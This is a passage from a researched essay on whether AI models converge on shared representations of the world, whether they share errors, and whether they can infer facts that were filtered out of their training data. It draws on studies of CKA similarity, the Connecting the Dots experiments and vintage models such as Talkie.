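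Another of their tests suggests that meaning contributes. They gave one model the original sentences and the other an altered version. Paraphrasing lowered the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order lowered it to 0.22. In a separate set of sentences, reversing the meaning, for example by changing "a person is riding" to "nobody is riding", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "the president advised the doctor", made almost no difference. The models' agreement therefore depends on more than which words occur, but it is insensitive to some very important distinctions about the world.

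### What the training objective contributes

A model's objective is what training rewards, such as predicting the next token or giving a picture the right label. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) examined the objective's role with 64 vision models and 23 collections of pictures. Some models had learnt from labelled pictures, some from pictures with text, and others, called self-supervised, from pictures alone.

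The team computed the CKA score of every pair of models on each collection, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one collection, such as flowers, were also relatively similar on another, such as medical images of tissue. The correlation averaged 0.756 across all pairs of collections, so how model pairs rank on one collection predicts fairly well how they rank on another. Relative similarity was most stable among self-supervised models and least stable between models trained on labels and models trained on pictures and text. The design and size of the models mattered less. The team suspects that training with labels or captions ties a model to particular categories, which are less useful for pictures outside those categories.

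Models trained on pictures with text were the most similar to one another. However, the effects of training objective and data are hard to separate in this sample, because only these models had learnt from the very largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, had learnt from labels. The size of the training set seemed to matter little among models with large and varied training data, but less varied data made a noticeable difference.

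The link between skill and similarity also depended on the test pictures. When the pictures all showed one kind of thing, such as flowers, models that performed well were also similar to each other. On ImageNet, which contains many kinds of objects, many pairs of models performed well despite low similarity, perhaps because backgrounds and other context offer several ways to recognise an object. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic hypothesis holds for only some sets of pictures.

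Shang and colleagues, who compare the directions of steps between items, also found that the training objective affects how similar models are. MAE, a vision model that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, was less similar to other models than CLIP or DINO were. Among models with the same objective, the dataset made little difference. This is some evidence against the view that shared data explains all of the similarity, although different collections of web photographs are not independent sources.

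Some differences between models trained with different objectives may also be more superficial than they look. Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Most pairs of models were more similar when compared by these features than by their original representations, especially pairs trained on different kinds of data, and MAE's unusually low similarity largely disappeared. Models with different objectives may therefore represent many of the same attributes of things but weight and combine them differently.

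### Different kinds of data and untrained networks

The best evidence against the rival explanation comes from models that cannot have learnt from the same documents. DINO learns from pictures without text, and Llama learns from text. On individual captioned pictures, Shang and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.306 between the two. CLIP, which had learnt from pictures and captions together, scored almost the same with Llama, at 0.311. Training on captions is therefore not what makes vision models resemble language models by this measure. (Jha and colleagues' translation without matched pairs is weaker evidence on this point, since it worked best between models that had all learnt from text.)

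Untrained networks serve as a control for similarity that comes from the design alone. They scored close to zero in Shang and colleagues' comparison of directions, but another measure in the same study failed this control. It tested whether the offset between two models on one item matched their offset on another. Its values ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 and remained high for untrained networks, because it mostly picks up the difference between the two models' average positions. Even when untrained networks score low on a measure, the control cannot show whether the similarity between trained models comes from the world or from shared documents.

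Shang and colleagues admit that at the current scale "complete independence of training data is unattainable". The language models they compared draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia, and CLIP and similar vision models also share much of their data. They call models "independently trained" if they differ in design, objective, training procedure and selection of data, even if they share sources. They say that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world is an open question.

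Comparing models trained on pictures with models trained on text avoids shared documents, but the two kinds of data can still share a bias because people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Weddings and holidays are common in both, and a model could learn that emphasis from either. Pictures and text also distort the world in different ways. Bananas in photographs are usually yellow, but people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Bangachev and colleagues see this difference as a problem for Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument, which requires things to occur together equally often in every kind of data.

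The similarity is also much lower across kinds of data. On individual captioned pictures, the average agreement was 0.73 between two language models and 0.31 between a vision model and a language model. The language models' shared documents and training objective could explain part of this gap, and incomplete captions could explain another part, but these experiments do not show how much each contributes.

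### Training on corpora with no common source

A more direct test would train language models on separate bodies of text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) comes close on a small scale by comparing models that each learnt a single language, across 36 language pairs. The models share a design but have separate training texts and vocabularies, and an audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English texts. The paper applies CKA to sentences and their translations, with shuffled sentences as a control. The training texts range from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, which allows comparison across scales, but the largest models have only 125 million parameters. The texts may also share sources, because newspapers and encyclopedias in different languages often translate or summarise the same material.

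*Double Trouble* (2026) compares 310-million-parameter models trained on English alone with models of the same size trained on English and a second language, testing both on the same English concepts. Adding the second language changed where English concepts lay along 50 contrasts in meaning, and the change was larger than the variation between English-only models with different random starts. Even models that agreed on familiar words could differ on concepts that had not been used to align their representations. However, each combination of languages had only one training run, and the experiments measured the models' representations, not their answers, which may have been unaffected.

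To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to do something similar with large models. They would need two corpora that share no documents, translations or quotations, and no report could be the source of articles in both. Both corpora could describe the same earthquake if each account came from a different reporter who witnessed it, but not if both accounts were copied from the same news agency. Language models trained only on text from before the web could help, since they would share no web pages with other models.

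At each of several sizes, the researchers would train two models on the same corpus from different random starts, and two on the separate corpora, with the same objective and amount of text. They would then calculate

(*separate* − *shuffled*) / (*same* − *shuffled*)

Here *separate* and *same* are the similarity scores of the two pairs, and *shuffled* is the score when the test items no longer match. The result is the share of the attainable similarity that survives without a common source. In the following invented example, the shuffled score is always 0.05:

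| Model size | Same corpus | Separate corpora, if the world dominates | Share | Separate corpora, if shared data dominate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.45 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.15 | 25% |
| Medium | 0.55 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.175 | 25% |
| Large | 0.65 | 0.53 | 80% | 0.20 | 25% |

The score for separate corpora rises with size in both cases, so a rise alone would not distinguish between them. The researchers should check whether the share approaches 100%, and should calculate it separately for common and rare subjects. A high share for animals and weather would be little evidence of a high share for a virus that only a few laboratories have described.

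The main obstacle is finding enough independent text. Leading language models learn from trillions of tokens, and few bodies of writing that large developed without borrowing from one another. Researchers could use smaller corpora and repeat them during training, but they would be testing models with less knowledge than the ones whose convergence is in dispute.

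## Whether what models share is true

Large models trained on entirely separate corpora could agree with each other and still be wrong. In the 1760s most European chemists believed that burning things give off phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Suppose researchers trained one language model only on French chemistry books from that decade and another only on Swedish ones. Both models would presumably represent phlogiston as closely related to fire, charcoal and metals, even though they had no training documents in common.

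Agreement of this kind would not support the argument that filtering is futile, which needs models to converge on facts.

### Convergent realism and its critics

Convergent realists argue that science is approaching the truth, because its accurate predictions would be a miracle if the theories behind them were badly wrong. One could argue similarly that networks are probably approaching the truth, because their predictions are improving and they are becoming more alike.

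The philosopher Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) that many past theories were successful but false. For example, Augustin Fresnel's theory of light described waves in an invisible substance called the ether. It implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. François Arago confirmed this by experiment in 1818, but physicists later gave up the idea of the ether.

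Another classic reply is that several theories can fit the same evidence. In Tycho Brahe's system, the sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the sun, yet it gave the same positions of the planets in the sky as Copernicus's. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and the filtered patient records were an example of it.

Laudan's reply applies to networks only indirectly, because his evidence is a long record of discarded human theories and networks have no such record. But a network trained on text can learn the false theories of the people who wrote it. Realists also have an answer to Laudan that fits the Platonic hypothesis. John Worrall pointed out in 1989 that physicists kept Fresnel's equations after they abandoned the ether, and concluded that science keeps the mathematical structure of its successful theories. A model's kernel, its table of similarities, is likewise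 a structure of relations and doesn't describe what things are made of.

Underdetermination applies to neural networks too, because many different networks can fit the same training data equally well. The bias toward simple solutions that Huh and colleagues propose would explain why large networks still converge, but it can also lead them all to the same wrong solution.

### Two philosophical objections

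Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models trained on different kinds of data share a structure ("alignment" in their title means similarity of representations). They deny that this structure describes reality at its most fundamental level. One of their arguments concerns *P*(*Z*), the probability distribution that produces the events in Huh and colleagues' idealised world. It can be set out as follows:

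1. The thing that models supposedly converge on is either *P*(*Z*) itself or knowledge of *P*(*Z*).
2. *P*(*Z*) produces the events, so it is part of the world and not a representation of it.
3. Representations can converge only on another representation, so they cannot converge on *P*(*Z*).
4. Knowledge of *P*(*Z*) would be a representation, but then someone must explain in what sense a network knows anything, or admit that the word is a metaphor.

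The third premise is doubtful. Successive estimates can approach the true height of a mountain, even though the height is not an estimate. Ramidi and Scharp also describe how Huh and colleagues could answer the fourth point, by saying that the knowledge consists of the events' pointwise mutual information, which a network's kernel can approach. The objection therefore reveals loose wording more than a fatal flaw.

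Their counterexamples are harder to answer. In an English model, "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word for dragon lies near the Portuguese words for those. Pictures of dragons follow the same pattern, even though dragons don't exist. Words such as "hot" and "cold" raise a different problem. If someone warms one hand, cools the other and puts both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Models could agree perfectly on how people use these words and still have learnt about human sensation rather than about water.

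A defender of the convergence claim can say that stories about dragons are real events, and that a model which represents dragons as similar to serpents is right about the stories. This reply works, but it expands "reality" to include everything people write, true or false.

Ramidi and Scharp separate five easily confused claims: models share a structure, the shared part is growing, it is accurate, its accuracy is growing, and it describes the fundamental level of reality. They defend the first, find considerable evidence for the second, take no position on the two about accuracy, and reject the last. Similarity scores directly test only the first two. Ramidi and Scharp attribute all five claims to Huh and colleagues, but they base the attribution of the last largely on the allegory of the cave. They explain the shared structure by arguing that things people experience together also appear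 together in the texts and pictures people make. If so, models should also share the errors that people make because of their experience.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a different objection:

1. The evidence for convergence consists of similarity scores, which compare how two models' internal states vary with the input.
2. How a state varies with the input does not settle what the state is about.
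3. Without knowing what a state is about, nobody can tell a correct representation from a mistaken one.
4. Similarity alone therefore cannot show that models represent the structure of reality.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called the difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a network enters the same state for a picture of a dog and for a picture of a horse in poor light. The network has made a mistake about the horse if the state means "dog", but not if it means "dog or badly lit horse". Two networks that both do this will get a perfect similarity score on these pictures whichever the state means.

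Landau and Keren try to settle what a state represents by looking at what it does. In Nicholas Shea's theory, a system's states come to be about something when the system learns from feedback and relies on those states to succeed. To apply this theory, researchers would have to trace how later parts of a network use a state, which similarity scores do not measure. Landau and Keren also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' correction illustrates the disjunction problem, but the correction deals with similarity that arises by chance, which shuffling the captions reveals. The disjunction problem would remain even if two models had identical representations.

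Both objections allow a more modest reading, which Landau and Keren themselves describe. Models may be converging on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations, though the convergence doesn't show what that is. Huh and colleagues' proof also covers roughly this claim. For a language model, what produces the observations includes the people who wrote its training text, with their mistakes and inventions, and any filter the developer applied.

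### Good predictions without the mechanism

To test whether good predictions require the right mechanism, researchers need data whose mechanism they already know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate planets in ten million solar systems, then trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

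Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The team trained the network a little further to output this force, reasoning that a network which had learnt Newtonian mechanics would need few examples. It predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly. The team then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that described its answers on five new sets. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each set. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

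The test may have required information that the orbits did not contain. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly and is also harder to move. This could explain some of the errors, but not why a formula would leave out distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for other causes. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training the network had no information that neighbouring positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the network robust, and varied how many past positions it could use. Newton's law needs only two:

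next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to work out the acceleration, while one given many can fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

When the network was given two positions, the team could read the force from its internal numbers almost exactly (*R*² of about 0.999), but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, they could read the ellipse more accurately (0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions also predicted better, because many points average out the noise. Selecting for better prediction would therefore have favoured the ellipse over the force.

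Kepler's ellipses correctly describe the orbit of a single planet, but they don't explain it, and they are little help if a passing star disturbs the planet. The team showed that the force or the ellipse can be read from the network, but this does not prove that the network uses it.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks they trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, yet the legal moves on its wrong board often matched those on the real one. The network had apparently kept about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

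Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull but have very different internals. Each network computes a pixel's colour from its position. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. The team trained the second in the usual way to copy the first one's output. In the bred network, the skull's symmetry appeared in early layers, and changing one parameter could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing a parameter distorted the picture.

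These are toy networks, and only one of the two learnt in the usual way, so the result does not refute the claim that ordinary training leads networks to similar representations. But if the claim is true, networks trained in the ordinary way might all share the disorganised version.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still predict different effects from an intervention. For example, two models may both use a falling barometer to forecast storms, but only one may correctly predict that pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain.

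Today's language models were trained on text that includes Newton's laws, so their answers about ordinary physics show little about whether they can work out a mechanism themselves. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) instead tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on invented worlds. The models had to work out each world's laws, state them precisely and predict new cases. Six of 15 attempts passed in a world where force equals mass times velocity, and none passed in the more complicated Decay World. In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they used formulas from real physics. The pass rates are rough, with only 15 attempts per world, but the pattern suggests that different models could make the same mistake by applying a familiar rule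 where it does not hold.

### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with an expected 12.7%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the team accounted for which company made each model.

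Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may fall for the same trick question. Agreement above this baseline therefore doesn't have to come from shared training documents.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in much newer models. Each model judged which of two answers to a prompt was better, on 400 pairs with a reference verdict. The first two figures in each row below come from the paper, and the others are calculated from them. If *a* is the average accuracy and *ρ* the correlation between two judges' errors, both judges are wrong in a share (1 − *a*)² + *ρa*(1 − *a*) of cases.

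| Judges | Accuracy | Error correlation | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 11.6% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 6.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 0.6% |

The strongest judges come from three different companies, yet their errors are the most closely correlated. By the team's formula, *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so these three are equivalent to only about 1.4. But the share of cases in which two judges are both wrong falls from 16% to about 5% as the models improve, although a larger part of their remaining mistakes is shared.

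Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Question difficulty, measured by the weaker models' errors, explained almost none of the correlation on this test. Wrong reference verdicts could explain more. Suppose 4% of the verdicts are wrong, and all the judges are marked as mistaken in those cases because they gave the right answer. If each judge also makes independent mistakes in another 4% of cases, its accuracy is 92% and the correlation is about 0.48. The team found that adding label errors made little difference for ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many real mistakes that this result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

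*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which several models agreed on an answer that the key marked as wrong, and classed four as real shared errors. In one, all the models gave an energy per mole while the key gave the same quantity per gram, so the models shared a convention rather than a false belief about chemistry.

Other shared errors are more plausibly about facts. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies can share a wrong answer that each gives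 consistently when asked repeatedly, but the comparison covered only 46 questions.

Models should be especially likely to share errors about rarely discussed subjects, since a few sources may supply most of what they learn. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, usually because they credited a script with a feature it lacked. Fukui attributes these errors to the models' shared training corpus. However, the correct answers come from Fukui's own database, and 75 of the 172 errors concern whether a script is "used for religion", which can depend on the definition. The models were also small or fairly old.

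### Which errors better prediction can remove

Huh and colleagues' multitask argument is one reply to these findings. A false or partial model may work for one task and fail at another. A network that only predicts single orbits can use ellipses, but if it must also predict tides, falling stones and comets that pass close to Jupiter, one law of force works better than a separate method for each. Language models have to predict text about all of these subjects, so a false or partial model is less likely to work for them than for Vafa and colleagues' network. The falling share of joint errors in the table is consistent with this argument.

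The reply is strongest for regularities that show up in many different texts. A model that had learned the wrong boiling point for water would be worse at predicting recipes, chemistry exercises and accounts of cooking at high altitude, even if a few pages gave the same wrong value.

An isolated fact has no such protection. If an encyclopaedia misprints the birth year of a minor composer and twenty websites copy it, a model that learns the misprint will predict those websites better than one that learns the true year. More capacity and more training on the same pages only entrench the error. A state can create the same situation deliberately through propaganda.

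A training corpus often contains both a popular misconception and its correction. Many people write that humans use only 10% of their brains, and neurologists write that this is false. A capable model can learn to predict both groups, so it may have learned the correction and still repeat the mistake in some contexts. Disputed questions, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, are harder. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what each side will write, which it can do without settling who is right.

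The 1760s chemistry books contain both a shared error and evidence against it. Chemists already knew that metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if burning releases phlogiston. A strong learner might notice the conflict and infer that burning metals take something in. But some chemists explained the gain by saying that phlogiston had negative weight, and a model trained on their books would also have to predict that explanation. Pretraining would reward the better theory only to the extent that it helped the model predict the books.

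## Whether a model can recover what was removed

Whether a model can recover a removed fact depends on how the fact is connected to the text that remains. For example, a learner with only the chemistry books of the 1760s might infer that burning metals take in something from the air. It could not infer the name "oxygen", or the temperature at which the gas turns liquid, which nobody had yet measured.

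### Deduction, traces and arbitrary facts

Some removed facts can be deduced from the remaining text. A filter could delete every statement that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but a learner that knows what a prime number is can still prove it. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. Ordinary facts can be deduced too. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on text saying that Joe Biden was born in 1942 and that Stephen Hawking was born in the same year as Biden. Hawking's birth year follows, even if no document states it.

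For other facts, the remaining data contains evidence that makes them probable but doesn't prove them. Suppose a corpus omits a city's location but includes its distances from other cities. One distance places it on a circle around a known city. A second usually narrows the location to two points, and a third usually decides between them. If the distances are inaccurate, a learner needs more of them.

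In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala distinguished arbitrary facts, which don't follow from anything else, from facts a model can work out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction. A model can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the two numbers together, but it has to read somewhere that *The Shining* came out in 1977, because no rule implies the date. Many measured values are also arbitrary in this sense, because a learner can't calculate them without the measurement.

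Whether a model can deduce a deleted fact depends on what remains in the corpus. If a filter deletes the publication date of *The Shining* but leaves a magazine from 1977 that lists it among the year's new novels, a model can still deduce the date. A developer who wants to hide an arbitrary fact must therefore remove the indirect evidence as well as the direct statements. Once both are gone, a more capable model is no better at recovering the fact than a weak one.

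Dangerous knowledge usually mixes all three. A model may be able to derive from textbook principles why a chemical reaction works, and guess the best catalyst from similar reactions, but the exact temperature may be known only to those who measured it.

### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* used the example of the city to test out-of-context inference. Treutlein and colleagues gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337", then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known place. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known places were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not copy a close neighbour's location. The team also made the distances slightly inaccurate so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised.

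Afterwards they asked the model which city was meant, without including any of the training statements in the prompt or letting it write out any reasoning. Across ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which food people commonly eat in the city, with foods from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

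Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden information:

| Training data | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Results of single coin tosses | How biased each coin was | Models trained on a coin with 80% heads could usually be told from those trained on 70%, but their answers were often wrong |
| One input and one output at a time, for 19 named functions | Each function's formula, such as *x* + 14 | Right for most simple formulas, poor for more complex ones |
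| Inputs and outputs from two functions without names | Which two of five functions produced them | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each hidden number | An average probability of 80% for the right value |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, and the training data presented the tosses one at a time. In the function task, models handled unusual additions such as *x* + 883 as well as very familiar formulas.

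The team checked whether the model might instead be recalling training statements when it answered. They put up to 200 of the statements into the prompt, again without letting the model reason in writing. GPT-3.5 then essentially failed with the cities, the coins and the hidden numbers, so it had probably inferred its earlier answers during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, although the two models may also differ in design and training.

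The cities were easier to recover than a filtered fact would be, for two reasons. Every document in the additional training concerned the hidden cities, while in an ordinary corpus the traces of a removed fact are scattered among millions of unrelated pages. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. If a filter had removed Paris from its original training data, it could still have used the distances to infer that the city was in northern France and had French food, but not what the city was called. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

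### Two statements instead of five thousand

Hu and colleagues found almost no out-of-context inference in a task that looks simpler. They invented people with names like "ReverentDawn" and trained models on their birth years, or on which of them had the same birth year. Each answer followed from just two training statements. The main model, LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters, learnt the individual statements with over 90% accuracy, but hardly ever combined them:

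| Statements in training | Question | Chance | Accuracy after training | Accuracy with the statements in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people's birth years | Are they the same? | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| One birth year, and that another person shares it | What is the other person's birth year? | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Two people each share a third person's birth year | Do they share it with each other? | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

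Placing the two statements next to each other in the training text raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Training on worked examples of the same kind of inference also helped little. When Hu and colleagues taught the model to write down the relevant facts before answering, it got better at comparing two birth years but stayed at chance when it had to recall who shared a birth year with whom. They conclude that the model could reason well enough but had trouble retrieving what it had learnt.

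The two studies tested different things. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris makes thousands of training statements easier to predict, so training pushes the model towards that fact. Knowing that two invented people share a birth year makes no training statement easier to predict if the corpus already gives both years. This difference probably explains much of the gap in results, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also stronger models. It fits the futility argument's claim that training favours the recovery of removed facts when much of the remaining text depends on them. By the same reasoning, a model would not learn a fact that follows from two obscure papers during training, and would have to derive it when someone asks.

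Current systems are better equipped to do that because they can reason at length in writing before they answer. They are also far more capable in general than the models in either study, so the failures of 2024 are weak evidence of what current systems can't infer. The successes are more informative, since stronger models can presumably do at least as well.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Both studies added small, artificial datasets to models already trained on the modern web. A vintage model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen year, offers a more natural experiment. Its developers know what its training data leaves out, and they can check its answers against the later historical record.

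The largest is Talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026), which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. For comparison, the team trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913.

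Levine and colleagues gave Talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising each description was by the number of bits the model needed per byte of text. Surprise increased after 1930, rose most for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, but not in a modern Llama model. The vintage models evidently did not predict most of the twentieth century. However, descriptions of later events also use later vocabulary, and the measure does not separate the effect of an unfamiliar word such as "astronaut" from the effect of an unexpected event such as a moon landing.

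Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events and give the year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. Under the strict rule, an answer had to give the right year and add correct information that was not in the question. The looser rule, whose results are in brackets below, required only the additional information.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Earlier events explained | Later events explained |
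|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

Even Talkie gave full answers about only a third of the events before its cut-off, though its newspapers and books must have described many of them repeatedly. If a model often fails to recall facts stated in its training data, its failure to infer others from hints in that data is only weak evidence that they can't be inferred.

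### When a right answer is a leak

The few correct answers about later events may come from later text in the corpus rather than from reasoning. Asked about the American president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt. That could have been a good guess, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. But Talkie also named three of his laws, including the Agricultural Adjustment Act, with the wrong dates for two of them. It could not have worked out the title of a law passed in 1933 from what was known in 1930, so later text must have slipped into the corpus. Levine and colleagues confirm this, and report that the model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

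Arbitrary facts are therefore useful for detecting leaks. If a model knows names and titles from after its cut-off, its apparent discoveries may also come from leaked text. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that had started before 1913 and continued for decades. The library catalogue listed the year each series began, so the filter accepted the later volumes.

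Knowledge can also leak in after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's replies during post-training, and rewarded the replies Claude preferred. They accept that this inevitably gives the model some modern habits. After post-training, an earlier version spoke in lists, like a web article.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1930 does not reliably suppress its later knowledge. The paper also notes that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cut-off. Even Talkie's twin learnt from cleaner text on different subjects. Software read Talkie's books and newspapers from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text read this way learnt 30% as efficiently as one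 trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70%. The twin knew more than Talkie, but about half the gap disappeared once the team removed questions that made no sense in 1930. Part of the remaining gap may be due to scanning errors rather than missing facts.

### How a cut-off differs from a filter

A filter that deletes every statement about an event leaves behind later text that the event influenced, but a vintage model, trained only on text from before a cut-off date, never sees that later text. Nothing written by 1930 could reflect the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so if a model with a 1930 cut-off fails to predict the Act, that is weak evidence about whether a filter could keep a model trained on later text from inferring it.

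Discoveries make a fairer test, because the world they describe already existed. Levine and colleagues propose three: Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the photocopying process. Turing's main result is a theorem, which a learner could in principle have deduced from the mathematics of 1930. Carlson's process relied on known effects of light and static electricity, but he needed years of experiments to make it work.

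So far, the team has run a more modest test. They showed vintage models a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. The models solved far fewer problems than modern ones did, though they slowly improved with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, Talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. It wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which took only a very short deduction.

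### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model would receive the observations available before the theory, along with consistency requirements, and would have to invent principles like Einstein's.

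A corpus from 1911 would contain much of what Einstein used to develop general relativity. He had published special relativity in 1905 and had suggested in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mathematicians had studied curved spaces since the 1850s. But the theory does not follow from these materials alone. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was also consistent with special relativity. It predicted the wrong motion for Mercury and no bending of starlight by the sun. A model would have to find a suitable principle and work out its consequences, then use the few available observations to reject the alternatives.

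GPT-1900 is an early attempt at a test of this kind. Its developer trained it on about 22 billion tokens. According to the model's description, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer then rewarded it for reasoning about experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. In one of them, light knocks electrons out of a metal. The energy of each electron depends on the light's colour and not on its brightness, which makes little sense if light is only a wave. The description gives a score of 0.58 at what it calls an earlier milestone. But the task was to explain why the old physics fails, and a model can do that without arriving at Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy.

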